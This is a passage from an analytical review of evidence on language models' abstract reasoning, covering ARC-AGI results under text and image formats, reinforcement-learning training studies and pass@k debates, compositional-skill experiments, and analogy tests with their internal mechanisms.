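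The handicap explanation fits o3 better than it fits Claude. With images instead of text, o3's rate of correct answers fell by 46 points, but the rate at which it stated the intended rule fell by only 17, so it often still found the rule but failed to produce the grid. Claude's rates fell by 48 and 43 points, so it mostly failed to find the rule as well. Poor perception could still be the cause, since a model can't find a rule in examples it has misread. The stated rules can't confirm this, because they reveal hidden ability only when the model saw enough of the puzzle to use it.

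Answers can also understate a model's ability when the puzzles are presented as text. Claude stated the intended rule for 30% of the text puzzles it got wrong, partly because some correct grids were rejected for their formatting. In the runs without Python, its score would have risen from 60% to 72.5% if the team had accepted correct grids in other formats, such as those with brackets around the rows.

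Writing out a complicated grid may itself be a handicap for models. In ConceptARC's counting tasks, the answer is often a single row or column, and o3 solved 80% of them from text, against 61% for people. The clean-up tasks require the solver to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else, and o3 solved 47% of those, against 89% for people. In Mondorf and colleagues' new counting tasks, the solver has to show the count as stripes drawn over the original grid. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the best model in that study, solved only 33% of them, compared with 63% over all concepts. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that this way of showing the count may explain the low score. The tasks and models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but how hard counting is for models evidently depends on what they have to draw.

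### Right answers from other rules

In text, o3 and Gemini showed the opposite pattern, giving the right answer more often than they stated the intended rule. About 27% of each model's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's. Beger and colleagues put the figure for people at about 7%, but they could not classify another 19% of the human rules. Excluding those raises the human figure to 9%, still a third of o3's.

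One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them by number and taking the second smallest. This fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, though it has nothing to do with the middle. In another puzzle, several shapes overlap and the solver has to identify the one at the bottom. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one, but it would fail if a shape higher up had large holes.

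o3's mistakes show that the choice of rule matters. In 52% of the text puzzles it got wrong, its rule fitted every example but was not the intended one. Altogether, it found a rule that fitted the examples for about 86% of the test grids and the intended rule for 57%. It therefore had more trouble choosing the rule that people would consider natural than finding one that fitted. A defender of the scaling case could still argue that any rule that fits all the examples is an abstraction, even if it isn't the one the designer wanted, and Beger and colleagues don't call such rules wrong.

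That difficulty has little to do with misreading, since o3 must have read the examples well enough to fit a rule to them. This counts against the handicap explanation for o3's text scores, but it doesn't necessarily support the idea of a missing faculty. Across four text runs with different settings, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test grids. It could usually find the intended abstraction, but it didn't reliably choose it over other rules.

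Giving models the puzzles as digits may also have encouraged the unintended rules. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take similar shortcuts if they saw the digits. The format may also explain why people's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while models' rules mentioned cells, rows and columns. But unintended rules accompanied 19% of o3's correct answers from images, close to the 21% from text, although it may have used Python to turn the images back into numbers.

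A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer. The team found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases. But when they ran 48 of the text puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Although the overall percentages were stable, a model may not repeat a particular rule, such as Claude's for the overlapping shapes, if run again.

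Testing each puzzle on more grids can also reveal unintended rules. In the ten-grid test by Mondorf and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in fewer than a quarter. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one of the tested models solved all ten grids, so faulty puzzles can't explain most of the failures. Repeated runs could separate wrong rules from copying slips, since a wrong rule should fail on the same grids each time, while slips should affect different ones. Mondorf and colleagues ran every model three times, so it may be possible to check this with their existing data.

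### Pictures, digits and the ARC-AGI-1 scores

ARC Prize gives models the ARC-AGI grids as digits, and Beger and colleagues note that nearly all other evaluations do the same. Wang and colleagues are therefore mistaken about ARC-AGI when they justify their focus on images by saying that most frontier models take these benchmarks as images. Because the models received digits, trouble with seeing pictures can't explain why GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, or why o3 did so much better.

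For the models of 2025, digits were a much easier format than images. This weakens the complaint that ARC Prize handicaps models by not showing them the picture. It doesn't rule out the narrower complaint about long rows of digits, which could still be a bad format even though images are worse.

On easy ConceptARC puzzles, GPT-4o solved 14.6% and o3 solved 77.1% when given the same digits. The prompt asked GPT-4o to write out its reasoning, so the gap isn't simply due to a lack of written reasoning. o3 may have read the digits better, and its reasoning training or greater use of computation may also explain some of the gap. The team didn't classify GPT-4o's rules, though doing so might have shown whether it found rules it couldn't apply.

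No one seems to have repeated either study with the leading models of late 2026. If those models can now solve the same puzzles from images, the perceptual gap was a temporary weakness of the 2025 models. Explaining the 2024 rise, though, still requires testing the older models. A program could turn unpublished grids into exact lists of cells and coordinates, without grouping them into objects. GPT-4o and an early reasoning model would then state the rule for each puzzle, with the same limit on output length. If GPT-4o found the intended rule almost as often as the reasoning model, its low ARC score came largely from trouble handling grids. If it rarely did, reasoning training probably added something that better input could not supply.

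## Training experiments: does reinforcement learning add skill or draw out what was there?

Since 2025, several teams have compared publicly downloadable models before and after reasoning training. Some found that the training gave a model new skills, while others found that it only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

### How the training works

Many papers call reasoning training RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 with a widely used version called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

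1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each a reward, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the third step. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If only one answer is right, its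 advantage is +2.6, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

The procedure makes every token of a right answer more likely, including the useless ones, without identifying which steps in the chain of thought helped. Over many problems, useful steps appear in right answers more often than useless ones do, so the model gradually becomes more likely to produce the useful ones.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group and point out that the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has only about a 15% chance of getting at least one of eight answers right. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is below 0.1%. Reasoning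 training in its plain form can therefore only build on successes that the model already occasionally reaches on its own.

### R1-Zero and R1 on ARC

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero, from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Vector Institute's *DeepSeek-R1* lists four stages for R1: imitation of worked examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, imitation of the best answers from the second stage, and reinforcement learning on human preferences. R1-Zero started with reinforcement learning, without the worked examples.

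ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compares the two models on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1. It also quotes DeepSeek's own results on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students.

| Model | Worked examples | ARC-AGI-1 | Tokens per ARC task | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | – | – | – | about 40% |
| R1-Zero | No | 14% | 11,000 | 71% |
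| R1 | Yes | 15.8% | 6,000 | 76% |

The two ARC scores differ by about two tasks in a hundred, which could be luck. R1 used about half as many tokens, so the extra stages may have made its reasoning shorter rather than better. ARC Prize concluded that a model can learn to reason without human examples in fields where a program can check the answers, but needs them to reason well across a wider range of fields.

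This is the closest public comparison of a base model with its reasoning-trained versions on ARC, but it has no score for the base model. ARC Prize instead compared R1-Zero with GPT-4o, which scored 5% but comes from another company and wrote much shorter answers. If V3-Base would also have scored about 5%, the training added nine points on ARC and about thirty on AIME. A critic who thinks most of the benefit stays close to the practised problems would expect a gap of that size. ARC Prize also describes ARC-AGI-1 as similar to the mathematics and programming that R1-Zero trained on. If that is right, even the nine points are not evidence that the model can adapt to very different problems.

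### Success in many attempts

Yue and colleagues argue that the base model already contained the solutions. Their evidence is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that is right on only 2% of attempts therefore has a 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%, chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

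Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues report this pattern for models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model was ahead of its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

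The team also tracked one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, through a longer training run. The table gives its success rates on 821 contest problems it had not trained on, and on MATH500, an easier test.

| Training steps | Contest problems, pass@1 | Contest problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
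| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 on the contest problems fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps added only three points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by more than four. The drop in pass@256 therefore looks more like an effect of continued training on the same problems than of reinforcement learning itself. It also didn't occur on every benchmark. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and all six slightly raised pass@256 on MATH500, though there was hardly any room to improve.

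The claim that training didn't help models solve new problems rests partly on lists of which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. These numbers are small, and whether a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts can depend on luck.

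Guessing is a particular worry with AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that guessed uniformly at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning and found the same pattern in the remaining 18. They also read the chains of thought behind the base model's rarest successes. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six hardest problems they could judge, so the base model did more than guess, at least on most of these.

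They then measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, which was about the same as for its own more typical ones. But they used only two problems, and the measure averages over all the tokens in a solution, so a long solution can have an ordinary average even if it depends on one or two unlikely steps.

Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, which they attribute to new reasoning patterns from R1. They criticize current forms of reinforcement learning and leave open whether a larger training run would do better.

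If they are right, the training claim is much weaker, because the skill was there before reinforcement learning began. The no-faculty claim is rather stronger, because a model trained only to predict text had picked up methods for solving hard contest problems, even if it rarely used them properly. That gives scaling proponents a strong example of what Branwen had predicted.

### Problems gained and problems lost

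A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls, if it loses more than it gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training to check whether this happens. It finds that a fair share of the problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while other problems stopped being solvable.

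Some of those gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in a second set of 256, even without training. The proper control is to give the base model a second set of attempts at the problems it failed. Luck is a less likely explanation for another experiment in the same paper, which trained only on the hardest group of problems, where all eight attempts had failed at first. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. If that result holds for other models, the choice of training problems explains part of what Yue and colleagues observed.

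*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on problems that a model can no longer solve after training. The problems at risk are those the base model solves only rarely, where repeated attempts are most useful. A version of the training that protects these problems scored better mainly because the model lost fewer of them. The evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests, but it gives a practical reason to care about pass@k, because a system that makes many attempts and checks them, as Greenblatt's did on ARC, depends on varied attempts, and ordinary training can destroy that variety.

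Cai and colleagues got the clearest increase in the range of problems models could solve. They first gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of its ability. They then trained it on solutions that a stronger teacher model had written for 20 problems near that limit, and followed this with ordinary reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone had lowered it by half a point. This supports the training claim only in part, because the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, as they did when Yue's 7-billion-weight model learned from R1. Still, 20 problems is a very small amount of teaching.

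The ProRL project's prolonged training is another reply to Yue. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. Length alone can't explain the gain, because in Yue's run the range shrank as training went on.

### Learning to combine skills

Contest problems are a poor way to tell new skills from old ones, because nobody knows exactly what a base model was trained on. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If func_16 reverses a string and func_15 doubles every letter, then func_16("cat") is "tac" and func_15(func_16("cat")) is "ttaacc". A model can't work out the answer unless it has learned what each function does.

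Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, all 25 functions one at a time. They then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways. Finally, they tested the copies on combinations of functions that were not used in this second stage. A Level 2 problem nests two functions, a Level 3 problem nests three, and so on.

| Second stage of training | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
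|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | about 5% or less | about 1% |
| Imitation of its own correct Level 2 answers | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 | 64% | about 30% | about 15% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of those right. If nesting functions only compounded its errors, it would have solved 81% of Level 2 problems and 73% of Level 3. It solved far fewer, so it lacked the ability to combine functions, which greater accuracy on single functions would not have given it. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions partly taught it this ability, and it could then handle three or four functions, which it had never practised in that stage.

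The copy trained by imitation learned to predict the text of correct solutions to the same Level 2 problems instead of earning rewards, and it failed most new pairs. What the model learned therefore depended on the training method as well as the problems.

Yuan and colleagues also report that pass@k rose substantially on the hard combinations, which the starting model almost never solved even in many attempts. They use the term "reranking illusion" for the impression that training only reorders answers the model already had. They argue that this impression comes from tests that mix easy and hard problems, because the scores mostly reflect the reordering and obscure what the model learned on the hard ones.

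This result bears directly on Chollet's complaint that language models can't build a new program out of pieces of old ones, because an 8-billion-weight model learned to do something similar from rewards alone. However, for each problem the model was given the functions to apply and their order. In an ARC task, the solver sees only inputs and outputs and has to work out which operations to combine. Yuan and colleagues call their task deductive, while ARC is inductive, and induction is the harder part of abstraction.

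Their transfer test is a little closer to ARC. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, so the model has to choose the combination itself. A copy trained to combine string functions scored 35% on Level 3 problems without having practised combinations in Countdown, provided it had already learned the game's basic steps.

### When combination can be learned

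Other experiments didn't find this kind of learning. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised two mathematical skills separately and often got more than 69% right on each. They mostly failed when a problem needed both skills, and scored near zero on problems that required a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues think such training fails because it doesn't reward combining skills, and their own model trained on single functions failed too.

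*Select and Improve* (2026) is a harder case for them. Its problems chain together small calculations in modular arithmetic, and the training did reward combining them, in chains of three to five. The model improved a great deal if it had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it didn't improve at all, although it could do each calculation separately.

Qu (2026) offers a likely explanation in *Primitives and Paths*, which argues that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on the state of the base model. Qu trained three small models on invented combination problems. Some could reliably carry out every individual step but still learned nothing, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. After being given a modest number of worked combinations, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then produced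 large gains.

This would reconcile the two results. Yuan's model already solved about 5% of Level 3 problems before it practised combinations, so its training on the easier pairs presumably had successes to reinforce. The model in *Select and Improve* apparently had none until it saw examples. The zero-advantage group explains why the difference is so sharp, since training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view, though it calls the debate unresolved. It says that training mostly sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

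The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). It uses an artificial system of rules for rewriting symbols, in which the researchers chose all the pretraining data and could check every step the model wrote. The base model had learned the single steps and, weakly, some short chains of them, and reinforcement learning combined these into complete procedures. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, apparently an account of the same experiment, adds that the trained model solved problems the base model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Pretraining had to show the model how rules follow one another as well as the individual rules, which again suggests that reinforcement learning needs something to build on.

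*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation of how new solutions appear. It argues that reinforcement learning makes models better at single steps, which brings complete solutions within reach. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the problem in 0.6% of attempts. At 95% per step, it would solve it in 60% of them, without having been taught a new method. Yuan's results count against this as a complete explanation, since 90% accuracy on single functions didn't carry over to pairs, but both processes could be at work in ordinary mathematics training.

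Practice on combinations also helps with problems that aren't artificial. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. After training on such pairs, a model with 4 billion weights got 69% on three-part problems, compared with 40% after the same kind of training without pairs. Models with 8, 14 and 30 billion weights gained 27, 10 and 20 points. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, but practice on single skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them.

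These experiments are better evidence about the training claim than contest scores are, because the researchers knew what the models had and hadn't learned. They support a limited version of the claim, that reasoning training can teach a model to combine familiar operations in ways it hasn't practised if it already succeeds occasionally. They don't show a model discovering a new kind of operation, and most of them use small models and very regular problems.

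### Puzzle training and transfer to ARC

A team led by ByteDance tested whether practice on puzzles helps with ARC. *Enigmata* (2025) describes 36 kinds of puzzle, including sudoku, Minesweeper, code-breaking and logic riddles about liars. Programs check the answers to all 36 kinds and can generate as many new puzzles as needed for 30 of them. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, on a mixture of puzzles and mathematics.

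The trained model scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI-1. In the team's own tests, o1 scored 29.0%, o3-mini at high effort 25.8% and R1 17.8%. The team had included ARC's public training tasks in both stages of the model's training, so its score is not clear evidence that skill at ordinary puzzles carries over to abstraction. The tasks were in the first stage because ARC was too difficult for the model to learn otherwise. R1 wrote up to eight solutions for each task, and the team trained the Qwen model on the correct ones before starting reinforcement learning. *Enigmata* classes ARC as "in-domain", meaning that the model had trained on that kind of problem.

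Two other reasoning models with 32 billion weights suggest how much this practice matters. In the same tests, Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 7.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and a model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions scored 7.9%, although both are strong at mathematics, with 69% and 72% on AIME. The Enigmata model scored about 25 points higher on ARC. Its practice on ARC, its practice on other puzzles and R1's solutions to ARC tasks could each explain part of that lead, but we can't tell how much each contributed without a version that left ARC out of its training.

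*Enigmata* has better evidence of transfer in the other direction. Adding the puzzles to the training of a much larger ByteDance model, Seed1.5-Thinking, improved its results in advanced mathematics and science. Few of the puzzles have anything to do with science, so something more general than puzzle tricks must have carried over, perhaps a habit of checking its work. Amodei expects broader training to have this effect. But the model was already very good at those subjects, so these gains don't show that it can handle unfamiliar tasks.

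QwQ-32B's 7% score is more informative about the training claim, because reasoning training had made the model strong in mathematics but had helped it little on grid puzzles. Trouble reading the grids may have held it back, though a reasoning model has plenty of room to rewrite them in a form that is easier to read.

### Is a reliable answer a new skill?

If Yue and colleagues are largely right that reasoning training mostly turns rare successes into regular ones, a scaling proponent would answer that learning a skill usually looks like this. ARC allows two attempts, so a model that finds the right grid 2% of the time on each attempt passes about 4% of such tasks, while one that finds it 80% of the time passes 96%. By the same reasoning, a chess player who used to find the winning move once in fifty games and now nearly always finds it has learned something. A proponent could add that it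 makes little difference whether the ability came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning, because scale in the broad sense includes both.

A critic would object that correct attempts are selected with an answer key, not by the model. In a pass@256 test, someone uses the key to find the one success, which the model cannot identify itself. Training also uses the key to determine which attempts to reinforce. The model ends up with good habits for the kinds of problem that came with a key, which is crystallized skill in Cattell's sense, whereas new problems without a key require fluid intelligence. *OMEGA*'s near-zero scores on problems that require a new strategy fit this view. So does *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which finds that training changed which answers a model gives but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

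The critic's distinction is a good one, but it is harder to apply to ARC, because a solver can test a possible rule on each task's example pairs before it answers. Greenblatt's method relied on this. As ARC Prize explains, his system ran each of GPT-4o's programs on the examples to see which reproduced the right outputs. The jump from 5% to 43% means that GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, could produce many right solutions but rarely did. If reasoning training teaches a model to make and check such guesses by itself, on puzzles it has not seen, then the model has learned something that deserves to be called adaptation, though the right rule would still have to be among its guesses.

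The argument about pass@k settles less than either side tends to assume, because it is about whether a model could already solve a given problem before training, while the training claim is about problems unlike those in the training. The reliability a model gains from training could carry over to unfamiliar puzzles even if its pass@256 score did not rise. A model could also improve greatly at pass@256 in mathematics without getting better at anything else.

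A fairly cheap experiment could address both questions on ARC. DeepSeek has released V3-Base and R1-Zero, so researchers could write 100 new grid puzzles and give each model 256 attempts per puzzle. Lucky guesses would hardly matter, because a model is very unlikely to fill in a whole grid correctly by chance. At the 11 cents per task that ARC Prize reported for R1-Zero, that model's 25,600 attempts would cost about $2,800. If V3-Base solved nearly as many puzzles at least once as R1-Zero did, reinforcement learning would mainly have made an existing ability more reliable. If R1-Zero solved many puzzles that V3-Base never did, training on mathematics and code would have enabled it to solve a kind of puzzle that the training wasn't meant for.

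## Analogy tests and the mechanisms found inside models

Psychologists were arguing about whether language models can solve new problems before companies began reasoning training. Their favourite test is the analogy, in which the solver finds a rule in one case and applies it to another, much as in an ARC task. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such problems to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback but without reasoning training. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve analogies as a by-product of its training. If they are right, this is good evidence for the no-faculty claim. Critics soon altered the tests and got worse results, and other researchers have since looked inside models for the mechanism.

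### Matrices and letter strings

Raven's Progressive Matrices, one of the best-known tests of fluid intelligence, shows a 3×3 arrangement of shapes with the last one missing. Webb and colleagues made a text version with digits in place of shapes. Here is a problem of that kind with two rules:

```
[5 1]  [5 2]  [5 3]
[8 2]  [8 3]  [8 4]
[3 4]  [3 5]  [ ? ]
```

The left digit stays the same along each row and the right digit goes up by one, so the answer is [3 6]. In other problems, each row has the same three digits in a different order, or one column combines the digits of the other two.

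GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students from the University of California, Los Angeles, on every type of problem. Its odds of a right answer were 1.88 times theirs when it had to write the answer, and 6.27 times when it chose from a list. If the students got 50% right, odds 1.88 times theirs would mean about 65% right for GPT-3. The students varied widely, though, and the best one solved every problem. A replication by De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), also called *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the effects on the matrices with Mixtral-8x7B, whose weights are free to download.

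The second test used letter strings. A typical problem reads:

```
a b c d  →  a b c e
i j k l  →  ?
```

Only the last letter of the first string has changed, from d to e, but several rules describe that change. "The last letter becomes e" gives i j k e. "Every d becomes e" leaves i j k l unchanged. "The last letter moves one place along the alphabet" gives i j k m, which is what most people answer. Harder versions add what Webb and colleagues call generalizations, or differences between the two strings. If the second string is i i j j k k l l, for example, the solver has to treat each pair as one letter to get i i j j k k m m. GPT-3 also beat the average of 57 students on letter-string problems, mainly because it did better on those without generalizations. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times theirs.

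GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same problems, which Webb and colleagues take as a sign that they used a similar process. This is weak evidence, because a matrix with three different rules would be harder than one with a single rule for almost any solver.

The same model solved only 85 of the 800 public ARC tasks when Mirchandani and colleagues tested it. The handicap explanation can account for this contrast. A matrix has nine short cells, and its digits are already separated, so GPT-3 had no objects to pick out. But the matrices also use only a few rule types, while almost every ARC task has its own rule. A model could do well on the matrices by recognising which familiar type applies, which would help little on ARC.

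### Shuffled alphabets and moved blanks

The alphabet appears in its usual order all over the internet, so GPT-3 might have solved the letter-string problems because they resembled text it had seen. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, disputed the claim that GPT-3 had a general ability, and tested it on a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test. They moved 2 to 20 letters to new places, or replaced the alphabet with an invented sequence of symbols, and included the new order in the prompt.

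Suppose the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and the problem is:

```
x y l k  →  x y l w
t n j r  →  ?
```

In this alphabet w comes after k and q comes after r, so the answer is t n j q. A solver that fell back on the ordinary alphabet would write t n j s.

Lewis and Mitchell gave the problems to 263 people and three OpenAI models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all alphabets, including the ordinary one.

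| Solver | Plain problems | One generalization | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On plain problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones and worst with symbols. The averages therefore understate the gap between models and people on unfamiliar material.

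The best evidence that people are more robust comes from the simplest problems, because their advantage is less clear on harder ones. People's accuracy also dropped sharply on problems that combined a symbol alphabet with one generalization, and with three generalizations, people and models both did poorly with every alphabet. GPT-3's near-tie with people in the second column is misleading because GPT-3's figure leaves out the symbol problems.

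Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit matrices, either by moving the blank from the last cell to a random one or by replacing the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Symbols made hardly any difference here, although they lowered GPT-5.2's scores on ARC grids. The comparison isn't exact. Symbols have no natural order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out problems in which digits rise or fall. Webb and colleagues had found those problems harder than the others, so leaving them out may have hidden a drop in scores.

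Both models' scores fell by 33 points when the blank was moved, while people's scores did not fall. GPT-4 correctly named the blank's position in all nine places when asked, so it hadn't misunderstood the layout. One possible reason for the drop is that when the blank is in the last cell, solving the problem is ordinary text prediction because the answer comes next. When the blank is in the middle, the model also has to use what comes after it, and the prompt told it to give only the answer, with no room for working. The format could therefore have put the models at a disadvantage. The drop could also mean that the models had learned to continue a pattern without grasping the rule behind it, since a solver that knows the rule can fill any cell.

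### What the code contributed

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to both critiques of the letter-string tests. They argue that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver must work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. They also argue that language models count badly. They used Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, with steps of one or two places, and tested GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code.

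GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right. With code it did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference between them. When Webb and colleagues told the code-running version not to use code, it got 22.5%, so the gain came from the code. Asking GPT-4 without code to reason step by step helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people and the version with code.

This is the handicap explanation applied to different material. The shuffled alphabet corresponds to the long line of digits, and the positions correspond to the object lists that helped GPT-4 on ARC. The new evidence is better in one respect. On ARC, the search program ARGA had chosen the objects for GPT-4. Here GPT-4 was prompted only to solve a puzzle, and it wrote code to convert the letters to positions without being told to.

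Whether the code removed a side obstacle or did part of the reasoning is easier to judge from the example. Code that looks up positions turns the problem into this:

```
1 2 3 4     →  1 2 3 5
9 10 11 12  →  ?
```

GPT-4 still has to notice that the last number goes up by one, apply that to the second row and convert 13 back into q, and the code does neither of the first two steps. But the code turns a strange problem into a very familiar one, and Lewis and Mitchell had shuffled the alphabet to take the familiar version away. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that this is a central part of analogy. This is a fair point in GPT-4's favour, since it found the restatement without help.

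Difficulty with counting is a less convincing explanation for the failures. When the step is one place, a solver only needs to find a letter in the printed alphabet and read the next one. Lewis and Mitchell tested this and found that the models could generally name the letter before or after a given one, even in altered alphabets. Webb and colleagues report a different test, in which GPT-4 had to state the distance between two letters. For distances between −2 and 2, it was right only 10.8% of the time. Guessing within that range would do better, so GPT-4 may have made a systematic error, such as measuring distances in the ordinary alphabet. That would be a habit from its training data, as the critics suspected.

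The two checks are compatible if it's easier for a model to name a letter's neighbour than to notice that two letters are neighbours. To see what changed between x y l k and x y l w, a solver has to notice that k and w are neighbours. If so, the code did a small, mechanical part of finding the rule, and GPT-4 did the rest. A test that printed each letter's position number next to it and allowed no code would show how much of the difficulty came from looking up positions.

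The human-level result also needs some caution. In an earlier version of the same paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) scored the code-assisted answers by hand, so they used only 120 problems, compared with 600 for GPT-4 alone. With 120 problems, the margin of error is up to nine percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate gap between GPT-4 and people.

The reply doesn't address the other findings. Difficulty with counting can't explain why GPT-4 did worse when the blank was moved, or why the order of the answers affected it on a third test, which asked which of two stories was analogous to another. In the original data, GPT-4 chose correctly for 16 of 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 11 when it came second. Neither side tested a reasoning model, so the results apply only to models without reasoning training. A reasoning model could number the alphabet in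 its chain of thought, and might then not need code.

### Three kinds of attention head

Because a correct answer doesn't show how a model reached it, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined the parts of the network in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Taylor Webb, the first author of the analogy studies, is also an author of this paper.

Language models consist of a stack of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3.1 70B, the Meta model in the main experiments, has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Yang and colleagues gave it patterns made of random tokens:

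```
iac    ilege  iac
ptest  yi     ptest
ks     ixe    ?
```

The rule is ABA, so the answer is ks. Under the other rule, ABB, it would be ixe. Because the tokens are random, a model can't rely on which words usually go together. With two complete examples, Llama got 95% right. Yang and colleagues found that the work takes place in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens within each example. The third token, iac, matches the first, so the heads mark it as an A. Under ABB it would match the second and become a B.
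2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the sequence of marks. The two complete examples both run A, B, A, so after A and B the next mark should be A.
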